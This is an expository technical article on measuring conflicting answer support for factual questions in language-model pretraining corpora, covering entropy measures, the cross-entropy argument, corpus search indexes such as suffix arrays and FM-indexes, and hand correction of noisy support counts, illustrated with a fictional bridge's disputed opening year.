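# Measuring conflicting answer support in language-model pretraining corpora

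## What conflicting answer support is

A language model learns most of its facts from a pretraining corpus, a very large collection of text. For many factual questions, the corpus contains more than one answer. Suppose 60 documents give 1887 as the year the fictional Aldermoor Bridge opened, 30 give 1889 and 10 give 1890. The corpus then has conflicting answer support for the question of when the bridge opened. Because this is a property of the text, researchers can examine it before training any model.

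Each of the three years is a candidate answer, which includes every way of writing that year ("1887", "eighteen eighty-seven"). A candidate answer's support count is the number of documents that support it, and the three counts add up to a total support of 100. Dividing each count by the total gives the corpus answer distribution of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Finding the documents and deciding which year each one supports is a separate problem.

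Entropy condenses such a distribution into one number. For shares $p_a$ it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_a p_a \log p_a ,$$

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The corpus answer entropy is 0 when every document agrees and $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ when three answers split the support evenly. For the bridge it is about 0.90, so the lead of 1887 takes only a little off the maximum.

### From the corpus to the model

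During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text, called the context, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next, whether or not the text is true. This process repeats over the whole corpus. For the context "The Aldermoor Bridge opened in", the model answer distribution is the set of probabilities that the model gives to the three years.

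The model computes those probabilities through a stack of layers, each of which produces a vector for each token, called the hidden state. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) write the last step as $Wh$, where $h$ is the final vector for the context and $W$ is a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. This product is a list of scores, called logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Whatever the model has learned about the spread of answers must therefore leave some trace in $h$.

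The trace may be faint, though. In the analysis by Zhao and colleagues, very long training gives contexts with the same set of possible next tokens vectors that point in almost the same direction, whatever the frequencies of those tokens. A separate component of each vector still reflects the frequencies, but it contributes less and less to the direction. A second bridge with an even split over 1887, 1889 and 1890 would end up with a vector nearly parallel to Aldermoor's. The theory assumes that vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. Large models have fewer, so the result is more a reason for caution than a prediction about them.

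A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states. The probes in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) detect whether a passage in the prompt clashes with what the model Llama2-7B learned in training. The signal peaks around the 13th and 14th layers and then weakens. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but doesn't establish whether the model uses it.

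### Where competing answers come from

Two answers contradict each other when they cannot both be right about the same subject, attribute and time. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, apply nearly this test. They collected 1,094 questions on which web documents give incompatible accounts of one attribute of one subject. For example, one website gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, use a stricter rule for biographies of fictional people. Two biographies conflict only if they describe the same person and agree on every attribute except one.

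Errors and misinformation produce true contradictions. A clerk copies 1887 as 1889, other writers copy the clerk, and at least one of the two years is wrong. Disputed facts are also true contradictions, but each side has some evidence and the matter is unsettled. To find disputes, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, searched Wikipedia's logs for edits that the next edit undid, filtered out vandalism and rewording, and obtained 694 questions. Their annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.44 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), and the researchers concede that some misinformation may have slipped in. Disputes are evidently hard to tell from errors, even for people reading the text.

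The remaining sources of competing answers only look like contradictions.

Some answers conflict because the fact changed over time. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives the example of the chief executive of Amazon Web Services, who is Andy Jassy in older text and Matt Garman from June 2024. Both statements were true when written, and they conflict only when their dates are left out. The bridge's toll or owner can change in this way, but its opening year cannot. Marjanović and colleagues estimate how changeable a fact is from the number of edits to its entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. This is a rough proxy, since an edit may equally well correct a mistake.

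Two entities may share a name. Liu and Roth point out that George Washington is the name of both the first president of the United States and a jazz trombonist born in 1907. If there are two Aldermoor Bridges, one from 1887 and one from 1889, documents that give different dates can both be correct.

Answers can also conflict because the question is underspecified. Suppose trains first crossed a bridge in 1887, road traffic first crossed in 1889, and the official ceremony took place in 1890. All three years could answer the question of when the bridge opened. Liu and Roth report that more than half of the natural questions in AmbigQA, a dataset built to study ambiguity, were ambiguous in some way.

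Finally, answers may differ only in form or precision. "1887" is compatible with both "May 1887" and "the late 1880s", but "the late 1880s" is also compatible with "1889", so it cannot count as full support for either year. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) does not treat replacing an answer with an alias as a conflict, and accepts both forms as correct. Even with this replacement, the tested model gave an answer that matched neither form at least 15% of the time.

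So errors and disputes are the true contradictions. A count of years alone could split 60, 30 and 10 whether the cause is a copying error, two bridges with the same name or three senses of "opened", and the training loss does not distinguish these cases either. Wording the question carefully removes some of the false contradictions, but plenty of disagreement remains. Liu and Roth cite a finding that 25% of unambiguous factual questions return conflicting evidence when searched on Google.

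### Agreement, disagreement and scarcity

A model's uncertainty about the bridge depends on how much text the corpus contains about it and on whether that text is consistent. Three versions of the corpus show how these two factors differ.

| Documents on the opening year | Total support | Corpus answer entropy | Model one would expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 give 1887 | 100 | 0 | Confident of 1887 |
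| 60 give 1887, 30 give 1889, 10 give 1890 | 100 | 0.90 nats | Divided among three years |
| 1 gives 1887 | 1 | 0 | Unsure, over many plausible years |

In the second row the uncertainty is aleatoric: it remains because the data allow several answers, and more text with the same mixture would leave it where it is. In the third row it is epistemic, meaning that the model has learned too little, and more text would reduce it. Marjanović and colleagues liken conflict stored in a model to the aleatoric kind, and they note that competing information and missing information both flatten the model's output distribution. A flat distribution alone therefore does not reveal its cause. (The word "aleatoric" needs some care with a bridge, which after all opened when it opened. The uncertainty is irreducible relative to this corpus; a visit to the county archive might end it.)

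The corpus answer entropy has the opposite limitation. It is 0 whether one document or a hundred support the same answer, so it means little without the total support.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, show that the scarcity of a fact in training text can cause errors even when nothing in the text contradicts it. Their result applies to arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from the rest of the text, and to calibrated models, whose probabilities match actual frequencies. Under their conditions, such a model generates false statements with a probability close to the fraction of facts that occur exactly once in training, even if the training text contains no errors. They find no comparable statistical reason for false statements about facts that tend to recur.

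There is some evidence that the amount of text and its balance are separately related to what models recall. Pan and colleagues asked 32 models their questions without giving them any documents. The strongest, Kimi-K3, gave both accounts on 52.4% of questions, gave only one on 45.3%, and failed outright on 2.4%. They then counted the documents supporting each account. One standard deviation more text for the better-supported account was associated with 10.2 percentage points fewer outright failures and 14.2 points more one-sided answers. The same increase for the weaker account was associated with 15.1 points more complete answers. The count for the better-supported account thus tracks whether a model can recall the fact at all, while the count for the weaker account tracks whether it reports the disagreement. These are associations, and the counts come from a public corpus used in place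 of training data that developers have mostly not disclosed.

### Conflict in memory and conflict with the prompt

Once a model has trained on the 60, 30 and 10 documents, its parameters may store the incompatible years too. This is called intra-memory conflict. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) traces it to contradicting representations of a fact in the training data. Context-memory conflict is a clash between the prompt and what the model learned in training. It occurs if a user pastes in the text of a plaque that reads 1890 and the model learned 1887, even if every document in the corpus gave 1887. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) adds a third kind, inter-context conflict, in which two passages in the prompt disagree.

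Most experiments have studied conflicts involving the prompt. Intra-memory conflict is the relevant kind for a study of corpora, but the term has two uses. Xu and colleagues define it by behaviour, as a model giving different answers when the same question is worded differently. They list three causes: the training text, random sampling during generation, and knowledge editing (techniques that alter stored facts after training). One experiment in their survey found GPT-4 inconsistent on 13% of commonsense questions, but that figure doesn't show how many of those questions had conflicting text behind them. In the narrower sense, which is the useful one here, intra-memory conflict means that the model's parameters hold incompatible answers, and inconsistent behaviour is a symptom that can have several causes.

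### Why shares in the text should become probabilities

The expectation that a model will reproduce the corpus answer distribution comes from the training loss. Suppose the exact context "The Aldermoor Bridge opened in" occurs $n$ times in the training text, and answer $a$ follows it $n_a$ times, so that its share is $p_a = n_a/n$. Let $q_a$ be the probability that the model gives to $a$ after this context. An occurrence of $a$ costs the model $-\log q_a$, and the average cost, the cross-entropy, is

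$$L(q) = -\sum_a p_a \log q_a .$$

Subtracting and adding $\sum_a p_a \log p_a$ splits this in two:

$$L(q) = -\sum_a p_a \log p_a + \sum_a p_a \log \frac{p_a}{q_a} = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The first term is the entropy of the answers in the text, and no change to the model can lower it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities lie from the shares. Because $\log x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$,

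$$-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p_a \log \frac{q_a}{p_a} \le \sum_a (q_a - p_a) \le 0 ,$$

where the sums run over the answers that occur. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when $q_a = p_a$ for every answer. A model that gives the three years 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.90 nats. One that gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a loss of 1.85, about twice as much, even if 1887 is the true year.

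If a year takes several tokens, the same argument applies at each token, and the product of the matched probabilities is again the share of the whole answer. *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) proves the decomposition for entire sequences. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) extends it to all distinct contexts in a training set, where the loss reaches its floor only if the model matches the next-token shares after every context. In the bridge example, the logit of 1887 must exceed that of 1889 by $\log(0.6/0.3) \approx 0.69$. Tokens that never follow the context must get probability zero, which softmax cannot produce with finite parameters, so training can approach the floor but not reach it.

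All this assumes, among other things, that the model has enough capacity and that training finds the minimum. Zhao and colleagues came within about $10^{-4}$ of the floor, but with a four-layer model, a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) reports that a model with $k$ parameters and a vocabulary of $\omega$ tokens can fit arbitrary next-token distributions exactly for at most $k/(\omega-1)$ contexts. With 7 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the limit is about 70,000 contexts, far fewer than any real corpus contains. Real text is far from arbitrary and a model can exploit its regularities, but it cannot match every context exactly, and rare contexts seem the most likely to be matched poorly.

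The corpus must also contain enough data. If a context occurs only once, whatever followed it has a share of 1, but a single pass over that sentence is unlikely to bring the model to the minimum.

The derivation also covers only pretraining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the cross-entropy objective naturally leads to calibration, in a weak sense that involves a single probability threshold. It notes that later training, often with reinforcement learning, may make a model less calibrated.

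The assumption most at odds with real text is that the same context precedes each answer. Documents about the bridge differ in wording, style and surrounding detail. If guidebooks always give 1887 and railway histories always give 1889, a model can reach the minimum loss by predicting 1887 after guidebook prose and 1889 after railway prose, each with full confidence, so neither prediction reveals the conflict in the corpus. A user's question may also be a context that never occurs in the training text. The derivation then does not determine the answer probabilities. They depend on how the model generalises from its training contexts, which only experiments can establish.

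## Listing the competing answers and counting their support

To compare a model's answer probabilities with its corpus, a researcher needs a list of candidate answers to each question and a support count for each answer. Current search engines make counting fast. It is harder to decide what to count and to find out how many matches are genuine.

### Choosing the questions

Two public question sets contain many questions with several answers, although neither was built to study contradictions.

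In *AMBIGQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) took 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google and paid crowdworkers to find every plausible answer to each in English Wikipedia. The workers listed an average of 2.1 distinct answers per question. For each answer, they also wrote a narrower version of the question to which only that answer is correct. One question asks in which season Meredith and Derek marry in the television series *Grey's Anatomy*. They marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7. In a sample of 100 questions, the event was unclear in 39, the property in 27 and the person or thing in 23 (a question could be unclear in more than one way).

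For *MAQA*, Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) collected 2,042 questions that ask for a list, 642 on world knowledge and the rest on mathematics and commonsense reasoning. They made 592 of the world-knowledge questions by rewriting existing ones with GPT-4-turbo and checking the results by hand. These 592 have 4.5 answers on average. One asks who judged the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. Simon Cowell, Piers Morgan and Amanda Holden are all correct, so a corpus that names all three contains no disagreement on this question.

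A study of true conflict needs questions that have a single correct answer, such as a person's date of birth or the year a bridge opened. The web contradictions that Pan and colleagues collected and the Wikipedia disputes in *DYNAMICQA* come closer to this. Each question should specify the subject, the attribute and, if the fact can change, the time.

The question should also ask for exactly one answer, or the model may reply with a list. For this reason, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, had a language model rewrite their questions. For example, "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" became "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" They then created the datasets MAQA* and AmbigQA* by adding an answer distribution, estimated from counts in text, to each usable question from MAQA and AmbigQA.

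### Listing the candidate answers

Human annotators can supply candidate answers, but they miss some. When Min and colleagues compared two workers' answer lists for the same question, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 60.8 out of 100. They therefore had another worker review the lists for the development and test questions. Each training question had one worker and no review, and 47% of these questions ended up with more than one answer, compared with about half of the development questions. The researchers suspect that a lone worker overlooks answers. Annotators also look for correct answers, so they would leave out a false opening year even if a hundred pages repeated it. Knowledge bases such as Wikidata are good for names and aliases, but they have a similar gap because their editors try to keep errors out.

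Wrong answers for the candidate list can come from sampling a model. Tomov and colleagues drew 30 answers per question from each model they tested to estimate its answer distribution, and the same samples can be used to extend the list. An answer to which the model gives a probability of 0.1 will be missing from 30 samples about 4% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.02 more than half the time. If the whole list comes from the model under study, it will omit answers that the corpus supports but the model never gives, so the model and the corpus will seem to agree more than they do.

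The corpus can also provide candidates. Infini-gram (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024), a search engine built for corpora of trillions of tokens, can return every token that follows a given phrase, with its frequency. After "The Aldermoor Bridge opened in", it would return the first token of each year that appears there, such as 1887, 1889 or 1890, even if no annotator thought of that year. Each search covers only one wording, so reading a sample of passages about the bridge is useful too.

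The union of these lists seems safest for measuring conflict, with another category for passages that give an unlisted answer. Without that category, the total support is too low by an unknown amount.

### Merging aliases and checking for exclusion

Each candidate answer needs a list of all the strings that express it. AmbigQA represents an answer as a set of acceptable strings, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan", and no string belongs to two answers. For answers sampled from models, Tomov and colleagues merged two strings if a language model trained to judge entailment classified each as implying the other. That test would keep "May 1887" separate from "1887", because the first implies the second but the second doesn't imply the first. Counting support should only require that the passage's answer imply the candidate, so a passage that gives the date as "May 1887" supports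 "1887", but one that gives it as "the late 1880s" does not.

Summing the counts for each alias would count a document twice if it contains both "1887" and "eighteen eighty-seven". Searching for documents that contain either string avoids this.

The next step is to decide which pairs of answers contradict each other. Skipping this step can make compatible answers appear to conflict strongly. For the fire triangle, Tomov and colleagues counted 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. The entropy of that distribution is about 1.1 nats, almost the maximum for three answers and higher than the bridge's 0.90, yet all the passages are compatible.

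The narrower questions in AmbigQA help show whether two answers really conflict. For example, Wikipedia gives both 4 and 16 November 2001 as the release date of the first Harry Potter film. Annotators assigned the earlier date to the London premiere and the later one to the general release, so the dates answer different questions. If answers still conflict after the question is narrowed in this way, the conflict is more likely to be real.

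### Choosing the corpus and the unit

The best corpus to count is the one the model was trained on, but this is possible for only a few models. GPT-Neo and GPT-J, for example, were trained on the Pile, which is public. Liu, Min and colleagues indexed 380 billion tokens of the Pile, along with C4 (200 billion tokens), RedPajama (1.4 trillion) and Dolma (3 trillion). RedPajama imitates the training data of the first LLaMA models. For most other models, the researcher has to count a substitute corpus and hope that each answer's share of the support is similar in the actual training data.

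The count also depends on whether the unit is an occurrence, a passage or a document. A history of the bridge might mention 1887 forty times, and counting occurrences would give it the weight of forty short articles. If the unit is a whole document, the bridge and the year may appear hundreds of pages apart and still count as support. Liu, Min and colleagues found documents of 20 million tokens.

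Tomov and colleagues split English Wikipedia into about 65 million paragraphs and lists, averaging 65 words each. A bridge and a year that appear in the same short passage are more likely to be related than in a longer one, but a paragraph may refer to the bridge only as "it". Their example passages begin with the article title and section heading, which should identify the bridge in many of these cases.

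### Counting exact strings

The simplest support count is the number of times a sentence such as "The Aldermoor Bridge opened in 1887" occurs in the corpus. Reading a trillion tokens for every query would take too long, so search engines build an index once and reuse it.

Infini-gram counts strings with a suffix array. A suffix is the part of a text that runs from some position to the end. The text "banana" has six suffixes, which in alphabetical order are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The suffix array stores their starting positions in that order, as 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. Wherever a string occurs in the text, a suffix begins with it, and sorting puts all suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. To count "ana", the program finds the first and last suffixes that begin with it. These are second and third in the list, so the count is 2. The program finds each of them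 by binary search, which halves the remaining list at every step and takes about 40 steps for 1.4 trillion tokens.

The index takes 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for its place in the array. For RedPajama, that comes to roughly 10 terabytes, which Liu, Min and colleagues built in about two days on one machine with 128 processors. Counting a query takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, almost regardless of the query's length.

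For larger corpora, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, replaced the suffix array with an FM-index, a compressed structure that biologists use to search genomes. Its main part is a list of the character that comes just before each sorted suffix. With "#" marking the end of the text, "banana" gives:

| Row | Sorted suffix | Character before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | # | a |
| 2 | a# | n |
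| 3 | ana# | n |
| 4 | anana# | b |
| 5 | banana# | # |
| 6 | na# | a |
| 7 | nana# | a |

The search reads "ana" backwards. Suffixes that begin with "a" fill rows 2 to 4, and two of them have "n" before them, so "na" occurs twice. These are the first and second "n" in the right-hand column. Equal letters appear in the same order in both columns, so these two correspond to the first and second suffixes that begin with "n", in rows 6 and 7. Both suffixes have "a" before them, so "ana" occurs twice.

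The right-hand column is therefore enough for counting. It also compresses well, because equal characters tend to be adjacent. To locate matches in the text, the index stores every 32nd entry of the suffix array and computes the others on demand. The whole index is 0.44 times the size of the text, about 7% of what a full suffix array would take. Xu, Liu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes in the equivalent of 50 days on one machine. A short query takes up to 0.4 seconds, and a query of 1,000 characters takes 8 to 25 seconds, depending on the corpus. Displaying 3,000 characters of a document takes up to 4.5 seconds, because the program has to rebuild the text piece by piece.

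Long strings rarely match exactly by accident. Xu, Liu and colleagues used their index to look for test questions in training corpora, and flagged a question if at least 80% of its 50-character stretches appeared there. Only 1% to 3% of the flagged questions were false matches, mostly very short ones such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which appeared in an unrelated dialogue.

Exact-string searches miss other wordings of the same claim. A search for the sentence about the bridge will not find "the bridge, which the Duke opened in May 1887", and searches in infini-gram mini are also case-sensitive. A researcher can search for a dozen common wordings, but the result still depends on how writers phrase the claim. If guidebooks use "opened in 1887" and railway histories use "inaugurated in 1889", a search for "opened in" will favour 1887.

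### Counting co-occurrences

A looser search counts passages that contain both the answer and a keyword from the question, in any order and with anything in between. For the bridge, this means "Aldermoor Bridge" together with "1887" or "eighteen eighty-seven". Infini-gram can run these searches efficiently, but Infini-gram mini can't because it would first have to work out the position of every match.

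Tomov and colleagues used this method for MAQA* and AmbigQA*. They used GPT-4.1-mini to extract the main keyword from each question, reduced keywords and answers to their word stems, and retrieved every Wikipedia passage that contained both. They relied on Elsahar and colleagues' finding that a passage that names the subject and object of a fact usually states the fact.

This seems reasonable for a founder and a company, but less so for a bridge and a year, since an article about a bridge may mention twenty different years. It can also fail for founders, since "Steve Jobs was the CEO of Apple" contains both names but isn't about who founded the company. Another of their questions is where the New Orleans Saints played home games after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. One passage contains both the team and a correct answer, the Alamodome, but is about a pre-season game in 2001.

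To remove such passages, they asked the language model Gemma-3 12B whether the fact followed from each passage. They checked at most 1,000 passages per answer, a limit that few answers reached. They then divided the number of remaining passages for each answer by the total for all answers to get the answer distribution. For the question asking for one princess in *Frozen*, 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna give shares of 0.67 and 0.33.

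MAQA* and AmbigQA* exclude any question for which some candidate answer had no passages, which leaves 468 questions in MAQA* and 2,553 in AmbigQA*. This rule protects against failed searches, but it also removes questions on which the text is completely one-sided.

### Linking entities

String matching is unreliable when two things share a name or one thing has several names. An entity linker is a program that matches mentions in a text with entries in a database. It should link "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan" to the same entry, and George Washington the president and George Washington the trombonist to different entries. The support count for an answer is then the number of documents in which the linker finds both the subject and the answer.

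Running the linker over the corpus takes the most computation, but it only has to happen once. Tomov and colleagues used entities that Kandpal and colleagues had already extracted from the Pile. They ran the linker DBpedia Spotlight on their own questions and answers, and used Gemma-3 to choose when it proposed several entries for a question. The linker often found no entry, which left only 120 questions from MAQA and 861 from AmbigQA. Linking probably works less well for dates and quantities, because linkers mainly look for things like people, places and works. It also doesn't exclude passages that mention two entities without connecting them.

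### Retrieving passages and classifying them

The remaining method is to retrieve passages about the subject and have a model judge how each one relates to the answer. The Gemma-3 check is a simple version that allows only "yes" or "no". *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a model's response against a set of documents. It splits the response into single claims and, for each claim, gives every document one of three labels: supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. It treats a claim as conflicting if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. One of its two scores is the fraction of conflicting claims. The other is the number of contradicting documents divided by the number that support or contradict, averaged over the claims.

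Sixty documents support the claim that the Aldermoor Bridge opened in 1887 and 40 contradict it, so the ratio of contradicting documents to the total is 0.4. That ratio is the same whether the 40 all give 1889 or give several different years. To recover the full answer distribution, the classifier has to judge the passages against each candidate answer or extract the year from each passage.

The labels are good enough to be useful. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues used Gemini-3.5-Flash as the judge and correctly decided whether a claim had conflicting evidence for 93% of 2,293 test items. They found 90% of the conflicts and raised few false alarms. Recall was lowest, at 84%, on passages about different things with the same name. But an item counts as a conflict if the judge places at least one document on each side, so these figures don't measure how accurate a count of 60 against 40 would be.

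The researchers examined 50 of the errors and traced 28 to mistakes or outdated answers in the test data, 11 to documents that contradict themselves, 6 to faulty inference and 5 to confusion between entities.

ConflictScore counts a document as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it, which rewards carefully hedged responses. This rule needs changing for a corpus count, because "the late 1880s" might count for both 1887 and 1889. ConflictScore also treats reliable and unreliable sources alike, which the paper lists as a limitation. For a corpus measure this is arguably correct, since the training loss doesn't distinguish between them either.

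Cost limits the method to small sets of passages. Labelling the 2,293 items with Claude Haiku 4.5 took about six hours, at a list price of $1 per million input tokens. An answer in AmbigQA* has 1.2 million keyword matches in RedPajama on average. If we assume 150 tokens per passage, reading every match for one such answer would cost about $180, excluding output tokens. Running a cheap search and then a classifier on a random sample of the matches is more realistic.

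| Method | What counts as a match | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | One wording of the whole claim | Milliseconds to seconds per query, once the index exists | Misses other wordings |
| Co-occurrence | Keyword and answer in the same passage | Low with a suffix array, impractical with an FM-index | Includes passages that assert something else |
| Entity linking | Database entries for subject and answer in the same document | One pass of the linker over the corpus | Loses questions when the linker finds no entry |
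| Retrieval and classifier | A passage that supports the answer in the model's judgement | One judgement per passage and answer | Misjudges self-contradictory passages, and cannot recover what the search missed |

### How far Wikipedia can stand in for a training corpus

Tomov and colleagues chose Wikipedia as their main corpus because it is widely used for pretraining and they could check each passage in it. They then repeated the count on RedPajama through infini-gram, with keyword and answer at most 100 tokens apart, and on the Pile with entity linking. They had no access to the passages in these two corpora, so those counts include unchecked matches.

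| Corpus | Questions (MAQA*, AmbigQA*) | Mean count per answer | Mean entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 468, 2,553 | 115, 56 | 1.11, 0.64 |
| RedPajama | 470, 2,331 | 143,067, 1,220,813 | 0.99, 0.52 |
| The Pile | 120, 861 | 46,282, 19,882 | 0.97, 0.60 |

The counts differ by factors of hundreds to tens of thousands, but the average entropies are similar. To compare the distributions question by question, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ with average $m = \tfrac12(p+q)$, it is

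$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),$$

which is 0 when they are identical and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ when they have no answer in common. Between Wikipedia and RedPajama the mean is 0.05 for MAQA* and 0.07 for AmbigQA*. The largest mean for any pair of corpora is 0.10, between RedPajama and the Pile on AmbigQA*. The researchers call the divergences negligibly small in most cases.

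That reading of the averages is too favorable. If Wikipedia gave Elsa 0.67 and Anna 0.33, and another corpus gave the reverse, the divergence would be only about 0.06, less than the average for AmbigQA*. Most questions have divergences near zero, so a minority with large ones must be raising the average. For a typical question, the Wikipedia shares are probably close to those in a larger corpus, but for some questions even the leading answer may differ.

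The corpus and the counting method also change together, so a disagreement between two rows of the table could come from either. The comparison covers only questions that survived the zero-count rule in both corpora, which excludes cases where an answer appears in one corpus but not the other. The corpora also overlap, so some agreement between them is expected. Both contain Wikipedia, which makes up about 3% of the documents in RedPajama and 8% of those in the Pile, according to Liu, Min and colleagues, although most documents in both corpora come from other sources.

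The main limit on this conclusion is the choice of questions. Nearly all the answers in MAQA* and AmbigQA* are correct in some sense, so the agreement between corpora concerns how often people write about correct answers. It is unlikely to hold for errors, because Wikipedia's editors remove contradictions they notice and the rest of the web has no such editors. If 1889 is a clerk's mistake, for example, Wikipedia may never mention it while dozens of local websites repeat it.

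A total of 56 supporting mentions in Wikipedia is a poor estimate of how often the fact appeared in a model's training, so at best total support can rank questions from scarce to plentiful. Tomov and colleagues find that the models' answer distributions come closer to the Wikipedia shares as the counts rise, but they note that nobody has shown that models would reach those shares with unlimited data.

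Before relying on Wikipedia, a researcher can count the support for answers to a few hundred of the study's questions in both Wikipedia and an open web corpus, then examine each question where the counts diverge. If the answer with the most support often differs between the two, Wikipedia is the wrong substitute corpus for the study's questions.

### Errors in the counts

Suppose the 60, 30 and 10 documents for the Aldermoor Bridge are raw results of a co-occurrence search, and nobody has read them. The 30 documents for 1889 include one that says the bridge closed for repairs that year, one that says it did not open in 1889 as planned, and one that says guidebooks often give 1889 but the county records show 1887. The last two count as support for 1889 even though they deny that the bridge opened then. Searching for the exact sentence would not remove all such errors, since "It is a myth that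 the Aldermoor Bridge opened in 1889" contains it word for word. Only a reader or a classifier can catch negation and quoted falsehoods, and passages that set out a false claim before rejecting it are hard even for a classifier.

Some answers are common words or numbers, such as "heat", "fuel" or any year in a text about history, and can appear near the subject without stating the fact. This may explain why the standard deviation of the RedPajama counts for AmbigQA* is about 24 times the mean. A few answers must have a very large number of matches, and it is unlikely that most of them state the fact.

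The count misses other passages that support an answer without stating it directly. For example, a local history may say that the first trains crossed in the year of Queen Victoria's Golden Jubilee without saying that the year was 1887. Matching word stems and aliases finds simple variations in wording, but it does not find indirect references like this.

Researchers have to decide how to count duplicated pages. If twenty websites copy one article, the search finds twenty documents. They amount to one piece of evidence about when the bridge opened, but a model trained on all twenty received the sentence twenty times. A researcher who wants to predict the model's behaviour should keep the copies that were in its training data. If the developer removed duplicates before training, the researcher should remove them too, using the same rule if it is public.

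False matches tend to distort the counts for weaker answers most. The number of documents that mention 1890 near the bridge for some other reason has little to do with how many writers think the bridge opened then. If two documents support an answer and eight others match it by accident, the answer looks five times as strong as it is, while eight accidental matches would hardly change the much larger count for 1887.

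### Correcting the counts by hand

The remedy for false matches is to read some of them. For each candidate answer, the researcher draws a random sample of matching passages and records what fraction really assert the answer. This fraction is the precision, $\pi_a$. The corrected count is the raw count $c_a$ times the precision:

$$\hat{s}_a = \pi_a\, c_a .$$

Suppose that for the bridge the precision is 0.9 for 1887, 0.5 for 1889 and 0.2 for 1890.

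| Answer | Raw count | Precision | Corrected count | Raw share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1887 | 60 | 0.9 | 54 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 1889 | 30 | 0.5 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 1890 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The total support falls from 100 to 71, and the corpus answer entropy falls from 0.90 to about 0.64 nats, so much of the apparent conflict came from false matches in the search. If the precision had been 0.5 for all three years, the total would have halved, but the shares and the entropy would have stayed the same. Because a single precision figure for the whole question cannot change the shares, each answer needs its own sample.

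The sample must be random, because the first page of search results usually contains the best matches. If an answer has only 100 matching documents, it is simplest to read them all. If it has a million matches and the precision estimated from a sample of 100 is 0.5, the margin of error is about 0.1 either way, or 20% of the corrected count. At a precision of 0.2 the margin is about 0.08, or 40% of the count, so rare and doubtful answers need larger samples than popular ones. If a reader checks 50 passages and none supports the answer, the true precision could still be as high as 6%, which is 60,000 passages out of a million.

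A language model can do most of this reading if people label part of the sample to measure its errors. Two people should label that part independently, because one person's labels shouldn't be treated as the truth. Some labels in the ConflictScore test data were wrong.

This procedure corrects for false matches but not for missed passages. Suppose the search found 90% of the documents that support 1887 but only half of those that support 1889, because the railway histories phrase it differently. The true counts would then be 54/0.9 = 60 and 15/0.5 = 30. The raw ratio of two to one would have been right by luck, and the corrected ratio of 54 to 15 would be less accurate.

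Estimating how many supporting passages the search missed requires reading a sample of those it did not return. If 200 other paragraphs mention the bridge by name, and 3 of a random 50 support 1889 in different words, then the search missed about 12 and the count for 1889 rises from 15 to 27. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only three passages, and it leaves out any text that discusses the bridge without naming it.

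## Turning the counts into a measure of conflict

The same support counts can be used to calculate several measures of conflict, each suited to a different question. Let $s_a$ be the support count of candidate answer $a$, corrected for false matches where possible, $N$ the total support, and $K$ the number of answers with any support. As before, the share of an answer is $p_a = s_a/N$ and the corpus answer entropy is $H = -\sum_a p_a \log p_a$. $H$ is 0.898 nats for the raw bridge counts of 60, 30 and 10, and 0.637 nats for the corrected counts of 54, 15 and 2.

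*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) also divides co-occurrence counts by their total and uses the results as proxies for the probabilities in the pretraining data.

### Which question each measure answers

The exponential of the entropy, $D = e^H$, is easier to interpret than the entropy itself. Ecologists use it to measure species diversity. In *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, van Dam (2019) explains it as the number of equally common types that would be just as diverse. For a factual question, it is the effective number of answers. The raw bridge counts have an entropy of 0.898 nats, which gives $D = 2.45$, so the corpus is as divided as one with between two and three equally supported years. The corrected counts give $D = 1.89$.

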